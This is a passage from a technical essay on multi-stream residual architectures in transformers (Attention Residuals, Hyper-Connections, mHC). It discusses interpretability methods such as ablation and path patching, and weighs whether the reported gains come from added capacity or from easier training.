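- **Virtual weights** need the factor $M_{i\to\ell}$, which can differ from token to token. The composition score doesn't change, because the factor cancels when one divides by the sizes of the matrices. It can therefore be high for a link that the model has effectively switched off.
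- **Path patching** becomes easier to set up in the full version of Attention Residuals, where each reader has separate access to each output. But changing an output also changes the weights, so a researcher has to decide whether to hold them fixed.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, adapted ablation to a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. They recorded the mixing matrices in a normal run and held them fixed while setting two streams to zero in one layer. Then they restored one of the two. For one pair of streams, restoring the first removed 67% of the change in the model's predictions on average, and restoring the second removed 82%. These two streams therefore hold overlapping information but aren't interchangeable. The results may not apply to better models, since this one passed a check of its factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts. Zero is also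 an arbitrary replacement value, for the reasons given in an earlier section.

### More room or easier training?

The new designs also make networks easier to train, which could explain their gains even if the plain stream is wide enough. In the Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model with a plain residual stream, the layers' outputs grew with depth, because the stream's magnitude kept growing and later layers needed larger outputs to affect it. The earliest layers also received much larger gradients than the rest. Attention Residuals kept the outputs bounded and made the gradients more even. Both changes could improve training whether or not any layer needs to retrieve a particular earlier output.

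Some of the Kimi Team's comparisons support this explanation. Weights that don't depend on the text gave 0.017 of the 0.029 improvement in loss. DenseFormer, an older design, also lets each layer weight all earlier outputs with fixed numbers, yet its loss was 1.767, no better than the plain sum. Both designs give layers access to the same outputs, so the difference in loss presumably comes from how they scale or train the weights. But letting the weights depend on the text lowered the loss by a further 0.012, and that part of the gain looks more like selecting messages.

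An ablation by Xie and colleagues is also hard to explain by extra storage alone. They tested the original Hyper-Connections with only the mixing matrices learned, so every layer read the average of the streams and wrote equally to all of them. This gave 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.027. If the streams start as identical copies, they can differ only in how much weight they give to older and newer writes, so the improvement may come from adjusting those weights. In mHC, the same setup would do nothing, because identical streams that receive identical writes stay identical when each row of the mixing matrix sums to 1.

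The Kimi Team also varied the shape of the network while keeping computation and the number of active parameters fixed. The best ratio of width to number of layers was about 60 with the plain sum and 45 with Attention Residuals. This shift toward a narrower, deeper network would make sense if each vector no longer had to hold everything earlier layers wrote, but it would also occur if Attention Residuals made deep networks easier to train.

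The image experiments are harder to explain by easier training alone. The same architecture can predict clean pixels or velocity, but extra streams greatly improved only velocity prediction. Clean-pixel prediction had less to gain, and four streams also improved clean prediction from DINOv2 features, so easier training may still contribute. But it doesn't explain why a single route around the stream helped velocity prediction even more than four streams did. A similar test for language models would keep the architecture fixed and vary how much information the late layers need from the early ones. If extra streams provide room for messages, their benefit should grow as the late layers need more of this information.
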